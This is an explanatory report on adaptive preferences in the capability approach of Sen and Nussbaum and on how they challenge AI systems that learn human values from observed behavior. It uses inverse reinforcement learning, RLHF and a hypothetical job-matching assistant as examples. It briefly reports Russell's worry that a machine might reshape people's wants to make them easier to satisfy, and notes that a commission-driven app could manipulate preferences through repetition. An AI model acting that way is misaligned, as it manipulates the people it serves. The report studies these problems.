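# Adaptive preferences as a challenge to inferring values from observed behavior

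## What adaptive preferences are and how machines learn wants from behavior

An adaptive preference is one that forms or weakens in response to limited options. Most are harmless. People who grow up far from the sea, for example, seldom want a sailing boat. The contested cases arise when deprivation or oppression limits the options, and someone with little money, schooling or freedom comes to want little of these things. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used such cases to argue against judging how well people live by how fully their preferences are satisfied. Their argument also matters for the many AI systems that infer what people want from their behavior and act on the inference. Such a system, which this report calls a value learner, may mistake a person's resignation to limited options for contentment.

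### Wants, choices and opportunities

A preference ranks one option above another. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice. If Ben could have had tea or coffee and took tea, the observer infers that he prefers tea. To infer this, the observer has to know Ben's choice set, meaning the options he could have taken or seriously considered. If the café had run out of coffee, his taking tea would be no evidence that he prefers it to coffee.

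In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) identifies three advantages of using revealed preferences to guide an AI system: the system can access the data, welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly, and it could help the system respond to people in real time. He also notes that behavior gives information only about choices people actually face. Someone who has never been offered a university place, for example, has never revealed a preference about one.

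Sen and Nussbaum distinguish functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or holding a job. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be such a thing, whether or not the person takes it. The standard illustration compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Neither eats, so in that respect their functioning is the same, but the person fasting could eat and the person starving could not. Logs of behavior generally omit this difference, since they record what people did but not what else they could have done.

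### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach a bunch of grapes and walks off declaring that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster borrowed the story for his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, which gave adaptive preferences their name. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains that people with adaptive preferences reject a desire because they cannot satisfy it. She adds that writers on capabilities worry mainly about deprived people who adjust to bad circumstances over time and then report more well-being than those circumstances warrant.

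Foxes can walk away from grapes for other reasons, and it helps to picture each case with the branch lowered to the ground.

Suppose the fox once tasted fruit from this vine and found it sour. It leaves the lowered grapes alone because of what it learned about them, and the height of the branch played no part. Or suppose the fox thinks it over and decides it would rather have mice. It has changed its mind, and would have done so even if the grapes had always been within reach. A third fox still wants the grapes but has stopped jumping because it can't reach them, so when the branch comes down, it eats. The fox with an adaptive preference walks past grapes it could now have, because years of being unable to have them made it stop wanting them.

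A preference is adaptive when a person stops wanting something because it is unavailable, and would probably have kept wanting it otherwise. These distinctions blur in real lives. A person who gives up an ambition at twenty while still wanting it may have stopped wanting it by forty. The fox in the fable changes in two ways, since he comes to believe falsely that the grapes are sour and he also stops wanting them. A person can undergo either change without the other.

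### How a value learner works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The reward is easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody knows exactly how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward from behavior. The program starts with a record of what someone did, assumes that the behavior is a more or less efficient way of getting what the person wants, and searches for a reward function, a numerical scoring of outcomes, that would make this assumption true. The program can then pursue the person's aims in situations the record never covered, where a program that only copied the person's actions would have no aims to guide it.

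The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world use of the technique.

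Economists had been doing something very similar under another name. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and economists estimated what Danish car owners want from their behavior under the high tax. They then calculated how the same people would fare under a lower one, and concluded that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off. This calculation assumes that people's wants stay the same when their options change. That seems reasonable enough for cars, but the assumption fails for adaptive preferences, because they are wants shaped by the options people had.

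Economists who estimate people's preferences mostly stop there or go on to give advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls economics an inference culture, which aims to understand the world, and reinforcement learning a control culture, which aims to act in it. A value learner infers what a person wants and then acts on it, so a mistake about her wants becomes a mistake in how the system treats her.

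In plain inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only watches. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in this approach, using coffee as an example. First, a robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but it should aim to get them what they want, not to want coffee itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if alone, teaches the robot little. The robot would learn more if the person showed it where the spare beans are and if it could ask about the button with the steam symbol. The researchers therefore described a two-player game in which the human and the robot share one reward. Only the human knows what the reward is, but the robot must still try to maximize it. This is now called an assistance game.

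The original game assumes that the human's wants are fixed from the start and that the human knows them, and both assumptions matter for adaptation. Later work has relaxed them in various ways, but the basic setup persists. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) again begins with an objective that the human knows and the robot has to find out. A person whose wants have adapted appears to fit this description, because she knows what she wants now and will answer sincerely if the robot asks.

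Developers use the third method to train most chatbots. A language model has no clear winning condition like checkmate, so developers have to build a reward from human data, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, illustrates the difficulty with two chatbots that each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, so somebody has to say which is better. Developers collect many such judgments and fit a model that gives each answer a hidden score, so that the higher-scoring answers tend to be the ones people preferred. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

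A statistical survey with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that comparisons between pairs determine only the differences between these scores, not their level. Choosing the better of two dreadful poems can therefore produce the same data as choosing the better of two superb ones. Likewise, if a deprived person chooses between two bad jobs, a record of the choice does not show that both were bad.

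The three methods share a premise, which *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) made explicit by treating every kind of human signal as a roughly rational choice from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have demonstrated, and switching a robot off is a choice against letting it continue. Even shoes lined up neatly by the door are evidence, because someone took the trouble to line them up. Except in explicit comparisons, though, the designer has to assume what the options were. Jeon, Milli and Dragan warn that a designer who gets them wrong may learn the wrong reward.

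Stuart Russell turned this approach into a general program for AI. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he restates the three principles of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. A machine should have no objective except to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

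The second principle contributes most to safety, because a machine that is unsure what people want has reason to ask, to act cautiously, and to let them switch it off. Adaptive preferences challenge the third principle. If circumstances have shaped a person's wants, more behavior from the same circumstances only confirms what the machine already believes. Russell lists the plasticity of preferences among the open problems, both because it is hard to decide on behalf of someone whose wants change and because a machine might change people's wants to make them easier to satisfy.

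*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the second worry further and argues that people partly form their preferences while dealing with AI systems, so those preferences change as the system tries to learn them. Adaptation to deprivation starts earlier, since poverty or prejudice may have shaped a person's preferences for decades before the system first observes them.

### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

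Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, on the whole have no settled view of how values differ from wants. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Google Research, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and scored each against a list of questions. Of these papers, 79 percent neither defined nor described "values". Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent, while 9 percent started from principles. Some form of utility maximization, which treats a person's choices as attempts to get the highest possible score on a single scale, appeared in 87 percent. Nine in ten did not specify whose values they meant.

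The way the papers were selected makes some of these figures less surprising. Smart and colleagues started with four influential papers on training AI systems from human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Preferences and utility functions will be common in papers selected this way, and the reviewers note that utility maximization is built into the method. They also report that 53 percent of the papers treated values as static. This would be the most relevant figure for adaptation, but the annotators agreed on that question only about half the time. The missing definitions are harder to explain by sampling. The annotators agreed on those in three cases out of four, and a separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), also found definitions that were diverse,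 often shallow and sometimes absent.

The field was aware of the problem, though. In 2020, Gabriel gave three reasons not to align AI with revealed preferences: people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, some preferences harm the people who have them, and some are about how other people should live. He quoted Sen on people who reconcile themselves to deprivation, and warned that a system responding to preferences alone could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

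### Asha and the job-matching assistant

In a hypothetical case, Asha looks for work through an app whose AI assistant learns from her choices which openings to show her. For two years she has taken one poorly paid job after another within walking distance of her home. The app has also shown her jobs across the city that she seems qualified for and that pay nearly twice as much, but she has never applied for one. There are at least four possible explanations.

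She may like it this way (taste). She knows the neighborhood, she enjoys being home by four, and extra money matters less to her than the assistant's designers might suppose. Outsiders tend to miss this. Robeyns's LibreTexts chapter includes the philosopher Serene Khader's list of errors that observers make when looking for adaptive preferences. These errors include misreading a trade-off between different parts of a good life and overlooking forms of flourishing in an unfamiliar class or culture.

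Another possibility is that Asha has no other job open to her (constraint). Her mother needs care at midday, and no bus would get Asha back in time. She would take a better job if she could. An assistant that counts every listing as an option she turned down will infer that she prefers low pay, which is the mistake about choice sets that Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe. Khader's list also includes the opposite error, where an observer mistakes an obstacle in a person's way for a feature of her psychology.

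She may instead falsely believe that no other job is open to her. Employers across the city would hire her, but she is sure they require a certificate she doesn't have. Robeyns counts it as an adaptive preference when a person fails to use a real opportunity because she believes it is closed to her. The distinction between a false belief and a faded want matters because a single piece of correct information may correct the belief but may not revive the want. Machine learning has made some progress in separating beliefs from wants. In simulations for *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two people shared a goal but held different beliefs about their surroundings, and the learning method recovered that goal from each person's choices.

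Finally, she may have stopped wanting more (adaptation). At twenty, Asha wanted to be a bookkeeper. She applied, heard nothing, and applied again, while relatives told her that bookkeeping offices did not hire people like her. Over the years the wish faded. Today she knows the offices would hire her, but the job no longer appeals to her.

| Explanation | If a better-paid job were open to Asha and she knew it | Help that would suit her |
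|---|---|---|
| Taste | She would pass it over | More local work |
| Constraint | She would take it | A bus, or care for her mother |
| Belief | She would take it | Accurate information about the job |
| Adaptation | She would pass it over, at least at first | Disputed |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and one can turn into another, as when a long-lasting constraint becomes an adaptation. The assistant's log looks the same in all four cases. The experiment in the middle column would not separate taste from adaptation even if the assistant could run it. Asking Asha might not either, since in both cases she could honestly say she is happy with the work she has. The assistant cannot wait for certainty, because tomorrow morning it will show her some jobs and leave out others. What should it conclude about what Asha wants, and what should it do for her?

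## The capabilities argument against taking wants at face value

If Asha has stopped wanting a better job, an assistant that goes by her choices will conclude that she is already well placed. Economists who measured welfare by satisfied preferences risked the same mistake long before anyone built a value learner. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum criticized both these economists and the utilitarian philosophers they drew on. Their argument combines a factual claim about how deprivation affects what people want with a moral claim about what a society owes people regardless of what they want.

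### Sen on pleasure, desire and choice

Economists have used "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or whatever a person's choices seem to maximize. Sen (1985) concluded in *The Standard of Living* that none of the three measures how well a person lives.

Sen objects to judging a person's well-being by pleasure alone. He describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. Sen agrees that happiness is worth having but denies that it is the only thing worth having, since the contented man is still ill and overworked. Being happy also differs from judging that things are good. A person can sensibly say that she still values something but has learned to be happy without it.

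Desire comes closer to judgment, because people usually desire what they value. But desiring something also takes a certain amount of hope, and Sen thinks that people whom society has treated badly often lack "the courage to desire" what luckier people desire as a matter of course. A poor woman who has no desire for schooling may value it as highly as anyone and simply be afraid of disappointment. Put together, his argument runs roughly like this:

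1. How well a person lives depends on what she can do and be. Her satisfaction is at most one part of that.
2. People tend to bring their desires into line with what they think they can get.
3. Deprivation and oppression reduce what people can get, and so reduce what many of them desire.
4. A deprived person may therefore fulfil most of her desires and still live badly, and her desires may understate what she would value if she thought about it seriously and without fear.
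5. So anyone who measures her life by fulfilled desires will rate it too highly, and anyone who shares out help by strength of desire will give her too little.

The second and third premises are factual claims. Sen supports them mainly with recognizable types, such as the "battered slave" and the "tamed housewife", and in other work with a 1944 survey in Bengal in which widows reported far less ill health than widowers. For the argument to work as a criticism of welfare economics, the premises only need to be true often. But Asha's assistant has to decide about one person, and the fact that deprived people often scale down their desires does not show that Asha has scaled down hers.

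Sen accepts that desires are evidence of what people value, at least in some contexts, and objects only to treating them as the measure of it.

Choice is the kind of utility that most resembles a value learner's data. Sen mainly objects that economists who rely on it confuse choosing something with benefiting from it. People do things for their country, their football team or a great aunt, and may gain little themselves. He adds that choice partly reflects desire and so shares most of its faults. The exception is the bias against the underdog, which arises when someone compares how strongly different people desire things. Choices alone don't provide that comparison, since each person chooses only for herself.

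This exception matters for AI. An assistant with one user may underrate what Asha values, but it cannot rank her below others because it doesn't compare her with anyone. The bias arises when a platform puts many people's inferred wants on one scale, for instance to decide whom to tell first about a scarce job opening. Asha's faint interest in bookkeeping would then rank below the strong interest of a graduate who has never doubted that offices hire people like him.

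Sen also shows that a person's ranking of her options can stay the same while her life gets worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in the first year a woman would get 8 units of happiness from one basket of goods and 10 from a better one. In the second year she is ill, and the same baskets would give her 3 and 5. If she has the first basket in the first year and the better one in the second, she now has the basket she ranks higher, but her happiness has fallen from 8 to 5. A value learner that recovered only her ranking, or only the gap of 2 between the baskets, would record an improvement.

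### A contented man with a claim to help

Sen had made a related argument six years earlier, in *Equality of What?* (1979), without relying on adaptation. He considers a disabled man and asks what different theories of fair distribution would give him. Utilitarians want the largest total of happiness, so they will give him less money than others if each extra bit of income adds less to his happiness than to theirs. A rule that favors the least happy will give him more. The philosopher John Rawls measured advantage by goods such as income, rights and opportunities, and on that measure the man gets nothing extra for the disability itself.

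Sen then changes one detail. The man is now as happy as everyone else, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition, or because he hopes for little and is delighted by rainbows, or because he expects a reward after death. The rule that favors the least happy no longer gives him priority either. Anyone who still thinks he should have help getting around needs a reason other than his happiness or his goods. Sen's reason is that the man cannot move about. He calls elementary abilities such as moving about basic capabilities.

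The low hopes in this story might be adaptive, but the jolly disposition isn't. A man born cheerful hasn't given anything up, and his claim to a wheelchair seems just as good. Sen says his case against the three rival measures stands even if readers reject capabilities as the replacement.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

Nussbaum added detail to this account with the stories of women she had met in India. She tells them in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) and in her book *Women and Human Development*, which gives a longer version of the argument.

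Vasanti, a woman from Ahmedabad, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and she did not yet think of herself as having rights that her husband was violating. Later she left him, and by the time Nussbaum met her she was helping other battered women take their cases to the police. During the marriage, her idea of what she could object to had shrunk, but she never liked being beaten, so an observer who took her staying as a preference for the marriage would have been wrong about her wants even at the time.

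Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her working life. The women did the heavier work for less pay, and only men could expect promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did the housework. As Nussbaum tells it, Jayamma accepted this as how things were, and neither protested nor thought that anyone was wronging her. Asking her whether she had a grievance would not have revealed one. But she may have minded and kept quiet. A woman who knows that she will lose her job if she complains, and that nothing will change, has good reason not to complain, and after enough years she may not bother to tell a visitor that she minds.

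In the third case, a group of badly malnourished women in the desert country near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, lived in a village with no reliable clean water. They did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy, since they had never known anything else. After a government program taught them about their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." Much of what held these women back was a false belief, which the program corrected with information. A doctor could also have found the malnutrition without asking what anyone wanted. The women became more discontented as their lives improved, so a satisfaction survey might have made the program look like a failure.

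A sympathetic philosopher collected these three stories on visits, and in two of them the women were looking back after changing their minds. The stories show that a woman who acquiesces may still want something different, may have no sense of injustice, or may be ignorant about her own body, but they can't show how common any of these is.

### Unreliable wants and real losses

Nussbaum makes two arguments here that are easy to confuse. The argument from adaptation is that wants are an unreliable guide to how people are doing, because bad conditions have distorted them. The argument from intrinsic worth is that lacking certain capabilities is bad for a person even if she doesn't mind, regardless of why she doesn't.

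The argument from adaptation can apply where the argument from intrinsic worth does not, and vice versa. Suppose a woman who grew up free, rich and well educated finds politics dull and would not notice if the government took away her vote. Nothing has distorted her wants, so the argument from adaptation does not apply to her, but according to the argument from intrinsic worth she would still lose something. Now suppose that poverty makes a fisherman's son give up his dream of owning a racing yacht. His preference has adapted, but few people would say that society owes him a yacht.

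They also have different implications for building a value learner. If deprivation distorts people's wants, a better model of the distortion might recover what they would otherwise want. But if some losses matter regardless of what people want, even a perfect reading of Asha's wants leaves out part of what the assistant should care about.

The argument from adaptation is also incomplete, because calling a preference distorted requires some idea of what it would look like undistorted. Showing that circumstances shaped the preference isn't enough, since circumstances shape every preference. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosophers Richard Brandt and Jon Elster looked for a standard in information, reasoning or the history of the preference. Nussbaum thinks these standards fail without some account of what is good for people, and she supplies one.

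### The list, the threshold and the filter

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and answers with a list of ten capabilities. The first three concern the body: living a life of normal length, having good health (with adequate food and shelter), and being safe from violence and free to move about. Three more concern the mind: using one's senses, imagination and thought with the help of an education, having emotional attachments, and forming and revising a plan of life, which she calls practical reason. The other four are living with others on terms of respect, living in relation to animals and nature, playing, and having control over one's environment, which covers political participation, property, and the chance to look for work on equal terms with others.

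Each of the ten capabilities has a minimum threshold, which this report calls a capability floor. A society that leaves any citizen below any of these floors is not fully just, however rich it is, and it cannot make up for one person's shortfall with another's surplus. Nussbaum leaves it to each society to specify the capabilities in more detail and describes the list as open to revision. She does not present the floors as a complete theory of justice.

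The list then determines which preferences count when a society settles its basic political principles. A preference for having a listed item counts even if it came from habit, but a habituated preference for going without one does not. For example, one sister may be raised to think that voting is for men and another to be proud of her vote. Only the second sister's attitude counts, although upbringing produced both.

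This looks like a double standard, and in a sense it is one. Nussbaum's defense is that people learn good preferences through habit as well as bad ones, so being learned through habit does not make a preference faulty. She judges a preference by whether it is for or against something that human dignity requires. A designer who adopted her filter would not need to know how Asha came by her wants, which Asha's log does not record. But the filter would then depend entirely on Nussbaum's list. She admits that the list contains items that many women have not wanted for themselves and that some still do not pursue, which invites the charge of paternalism.

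The filter is narrow because Nussbaum designed it for constitutions. It does not exclude Asha's habit of applying only for nearby jobs, because that habit is not a preference against having the chance to apply elsewhere. Nussbaum would ask whether bookkeeping offices hire people like Asha on equal terms. If they don't, Asha is below the threshold even if she has never complained.

### Why the goal is capability

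Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and then leave people to decide what to do with them. Someone with every opportunity for play may prefer to work all the time, and someone free to marry may choose celibacy. Nussbaum insists on the difference between pushing people into activities that others consider valuable and leaving the choice to them. (Children are an exception. She is willing to require that they go to school, since otherwise they would lack capabilities as adults.)

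A capability still requires more than a right on paper. Nussbaum points out that women in many countries have the right to vote but risk violence if they leave the house, so they cannot really take part in politics. She approves of India's decision to reserve a third of the seats on village councils for women because it tackles an obstacle that a formal right does not remove.

The focus on capability does much to protect people from officials who think they know best, but it leaves a puzzle about adaptation. If deprivation has worn away a person's wish to read, a new school in her village will not bring it back. The approach began with the suspicion that her wants are distorted, yet it leaves her to choose based on those same wants. Nussbaum's best reply is that practical reason is on the list too, so society also owes her the means to think critically about her own life. Nussbaum acknowledges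 that this notion of choice is an ideal of critical reflection, and that many people do not live that way.

### Why Sen will not fix a list

Sen accepts most of this but declines to write the list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) argues that people assess capabilities for different purposes, from measuring poverty to defining human rights, and that each purpose needs its own selection and weights. He wants public discussion to settle these, and thinks a "fixed and final" list would prevent them from reflecting what people later learn.

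Nussbaum finds this too vague to be useful. Some freedoms are trivial, some are harmful and some get in the way of others, so a theory of justice must specify which freedoms a government should guarantee. Sen's 1985 lectures contain a partial answer. Once people agree on which things matter, they can often compare two lives without agreeing on how much each thing matters, because one life is better in some respects and worse in none. This is often true when comparing the very rich with the very poor. Where each life is better in some respects, rough agreement on how much each thing matters may be enough, though sometimes nobody can say which life is better.

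Sen thought researchers could sometimes base the standard on what a society already agrees people need. He cites a study of Britain by Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley, who asked people which things everyone needs and found considerable agreement. By that standard, about a seventh of the population fell below the minimum. This method works well when most of the respondents are not among the worst off. In a village where everyone has adapted to dirty water, people might not list clean water as a need. Sen himself says a deeper analysis would require asking why people hold the opinions they do.

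Sen wants a procedure of public scrutiny that does not decide in advance what is good. Jansson (2016) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Sen nevertheless treats the scrutiny itself as valuable, which no earlier scrutiny established. If Jansson is right, Sen and Nussbaum both begin with some view of the good, though Sen assumes less than Nussbaum does.

Nussbaum and Sen agree on more than their dispute suggests. Neither wants a list that is closed forever, and Sen names plenty of capabilities when he needs examples. But the practical difference is large for a designer, because a program can check a person's situation against Nussbaum's ten headings today, while Sen's method requires somebody to organize a public discussion.

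### Whether people would go back

Nussbaum trusts the list over women who don't want what is on it, partly because people who gain these capabilities do not want to give them up. Women who have learned to read don't wish to be illiterate again, and Vasanti does not want her old view of marriage back. Nussbaum thinks this is because desires for food, health, safety, movement and the use of one's mind are a fairly permanent part of human nature, which a culture can dull but not get rid of.

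Some educated women take up the veil after years without it, and some leave careers to look after a home. These seem to be counterexamples, but Nussbaum replies that the women have changed their functioning and kept their capability. A woman who has chosen the veil can still take it off, and she need not want the state to deny other women the choice. A real counterexample would be someone who had enjoyed the option and wanted to lose it.

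The reply is consistent with the rest of her view, but it makes the claim hard to test, since people often give up activities but rarely get the chance to give up a capability. Literacy is an especially weak test because nobody can decide to forget how to read. Self-help groups and government programs had also helped some of the women Nussbaum met, and women who tried a new life and regretted it may have been harder to find. People also adapt to good conditions as well as bad ones, so if Asha spent five years in a bookkeeping office and then refused to go back to her old jobs, habit might explain part of her refusal. She would at least have tried both kinds of work, so it seems reasonable to give her verdict more weight than that of someone who has tried only one, though how much more is unclear.

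A deeper worry is that Nussbaum's list of capabilities depends partly on desire. She justifies it mainly by argument about human dignity, but she also thinks it matters that people would want these things if they were informed, unafraid and deliberating as equals. Those conditions correspond to education, safety and equal standing, which are already on the list. So she uses the list to decide whose desires to trust, and then cites those desires in support of it.

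The circularity is less damaging than it first appears because Nussbaum uses desire only as supporting evidence. Desire can still provide a check on her list of capabilities. If women across a whole region gained education and security and still saw no point in the capability for play, for example, she could take this as a reason to revise the list. But a critic who rejects her account of dignity will not be persuaded by the desires of people she selected using that account. To answer that critic, she has to argue that the capabilities have intrinsic worth, which she does by appealing to considered judgments about what a decent life requires. Those judgments may also be shaped by the upbringing of the people who make them.

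### From welfare economics to AI alignment

Gabriel applied this argument to AI alignment in 2020. After considering literal instructions and expressed intentions as things a system might align with, he raises three objections to revealed preferences. The last is that preferences adapt, so they are not a reliable guide to what people "really want or deserve". Wanting and deserving correspond to Nussbaum's two arguments. If Asha really wants more than she shows, the assistant has made a bad inference that better evidence might correct, but no evidence about her wants will be enough if she deserves more than she wants.

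Gabriel also writes that deprived people may mistakenly believe that what they have is all they are entitled to hope for. This describes Jayamma well. Unlike Asha's possible false belief about a certificate, this kind of mistake can't be corrected by looking up the hiring rules.

He next considers what people would want if they were rational and informed, but objects that such people could still have harmful aims. He then turns to well-being, meaning what is objectively good for a person, drawing directly on Sen and Nussbaum. He likes this option because most people agree that well-being includes health, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy and relationships. He thinks it addresses two of the central problems, because a system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves and would be less likely to harm others.

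He does not name adaptation as one of the two, although a capability standard has the most to offer there. An assistant that checked whether Asha could get a decent job would not need her to want one first. How well this works depends largely on how the designers learn what well-being consists of. Gabriel suggests using data on what people believe makes their own lives go well, together with evidence about what actually does. The women near Mahabubnagar believed that they were adequately fed, so data on their beliefs would have reintroduced the adaptation.

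Gabriel argues that a person's well-being does not settle what a system may do for her. Stealing might be in her interest, and punishing an innocent scapegoat might be in the interest of a whole society. A system that serves many people also needs to weigh their interests against each other and decide whether animals and future generations count. It may also need to protect things that matter apart from anyone's interests, such as the natural world. He concludes that AI should follow moral principles, which can let a person direct the system while setting objective limits on what it does for her. Since people disagree about morality, he thinks the task is to find principles they can still accept as fair.

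In practice, he says, such a system would align with people's beliefs about value. Adaptation can shape those beliefs too. Jayamma did not think of her pay as unjust, and if her employer and neighbors didn't either, a system aligned with the moral beliefs of the community around the kiln would not have classed the wages as wrong.

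## Correcting preferences without a list of human goods

Nussbaum decides which wants to trust by checking them against a list of things every person needs. Many philosophers and economists agree that deprivation can distort what people want, but would rather do without the list. They think a person's own preferences are enough to correct her wants, once someone allows for her mistakes and her history.

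John Harsanyi made the most direct case for this in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). The philosopher G. E. Moore had measured how well people live by mental states supposedly good in themselves, such as those involved in friendship or the enjoyment of art. Harsanyi answered that people plainly live for other things as well, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they shouldn't. He instead proposed a principle of preference autonomy, which says that the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for a person can only be that person's own wants and preferences.

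Harsanyi knew that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. He thought this made sense only if those wants conflict with what they want at a deeper level. Suppose a diner with a nut allergy orders the satay. The waiter who stops her needs no theory of the good life, because she already wants not to be ill.

AI designers have good reason to hope that adaptation works like this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common assumption in the field, that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. If adaptation only makes preferences harder to infer, designers can keep that aim and avoid having a company in one country decide what makes a good life in another.

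### What Asha would want if she knew more

Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are the ones her behavior shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions that get in the way of rational choice. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a fit state to choose.

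This works well if Asha is simply wrong about the certificate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values an office job at 10 and local work at 4, and that the effort and worry of applying amount to a loss of 1. If she gets no offer, she keeps her local work. Applying is worth it only if her chance of an offer times the gain of 6 is more than 1, so she needs a chance better than one in six. She thinks her chance without the certificate is 5 percent, which makes the expected gain 0.3, so she doesn't apply. If her real chance is 50 percent, the expected gain is 3, and her true preference is to apply even though her manifest preference is not to.

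A value learner built on Harsanyi's definition would estimate Asha's beliefs and wants separately, replace her false beliefs with true ones, and work out what she would then choose. It would need to know what she believes about each opening, how employers hire, and whether haste or fear affected her choices. Harsanyi conceded that people often lack reliable information about one another's manifest preferences, and even more so about their true ones.

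If her old wish has faded, the same calculation does not help. She might now value the office job at 3, so she would stay where she is even if someone guaranteed her an offer. She knows the facts and makes no mistake in reasoning about them.

Harsanyi also wanted society to give more weight to intense preferences, and he took a willingness to run risks as a sign of intensity. His example is a man who risks his life to escape a despotic government that tried to exclude him from a university education. Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with giving this man's education high priority, and few people would disagree. But a learner that measured intensity by risk would give less priority to the education of a neighbor who stayed behind, perhaps because he lacked the courage to desire that Sen described.

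In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind and sees whether the desire fades. Nobody may use prestige, praise, rewards or punishments to influence her. Brandt described this as value-free reflection, and drew on therapies that change people's behavior partly by confronting them with facts.

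Asha's case suits the procedure fairly well. After her applications went unanswered, she may have come to associate bookkeeping with humiliation, even at offices where she had never applied. To undo this, she could picture an ordinary week at one particular office and remind herself how it differs from the ones that ignored her. If her dislike faded and her old wish returned, her indifference would have been irrational by Brandt's standard. An assistant could try something similar by showing her accurate accounts of the work over several weeks and recording whether her interest grew. But advertisers also use repetition to make people like things, and the developer of an app that earned a commission on each placement might find it hard to keep to Brandt's rules.

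Brandt tried to keep his standard realistic by counting a desire as irrational only if repeated reflection would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects, in its chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, that wearing down an association is conditioning, not reasoning, so the standard can separate healthy desires from unhealthy ones but not rational desires from irrational ones. The book also argues that the word "would" still makes the test hypothetical. This seems too strict, since a glass that would break if dropped is fragile even if nobody drops it. A more serious problem is that Brandt's standard favors stubborn desires. Early, deep deprivation may leave preferences that no amount of reflection can shift, and these would count as rational.

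### How the preference came about

Jon Elster accepted that informed preferences can correct for ignorance but denied that they can correct for resignation. His chapter in Sen and Williams's collection begins with the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox thinks the grapes are sour, so by his own account he loses nothing if others get them. But he thinks they are sour only because he expected to go without. Elster asks why anyone should decide who gets the grapes based on a preference that the decision helped to produce.

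Elster illustrates the problem with the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that people before it were poor but wanted little, and that industry then raised their incomes but raised their hopes faster, leaving them richer and more frustrated. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must conclude that they were better off before. A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings cannot say which life was better, because people prefer the old life under their old preferences and the new life under their new ones. Elster found both results unacceptable, since the people had gained autonomy by escaping their adaptive preferences. He cites surveys of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Better prospects may have freed soldiers to want promotion, though he notes that inflated hopes could also explain the frustration.

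Elster's solution is to look at how a preference formed. He tentatively suggests a condition that autonomous preferences should meet. Let P₁ and P₂ be a person's strict preferences at two times when different sets of options are open to her. There should be no two options x and y for which both x P₁ y and y P₂ x. Her preferences may weaken into indifference, and her indifference may sharpen into a preference, but her preferences should not reverse. A fox who used to prefer raspberries to strawberries has no reason to reverse that preference when he gives up on grapes. In one of Elster's examples, which violates the condition, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he comes to rank being a guard above everything else, even freedom.

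Asha fails this condition. At twenty she ranked bookkeeping above local work, but she reversed that ranking after the offices seemed closed to her. If she had become indifferent between them, she would have passed. To apply the condition, a value learner would need her rankings from both periods, including her rankings of jobs she couldn't get, and a record of which jobs were open to her. Her app has only two years of clicks, all from after the change. Elster mentions a rougher sign that an assistant could look for over a lifetime of use: whether someone's preferences shift systematically whenever her options do. He warns that the correlation would be crude, because a person may adapt in one period of life and not in another.

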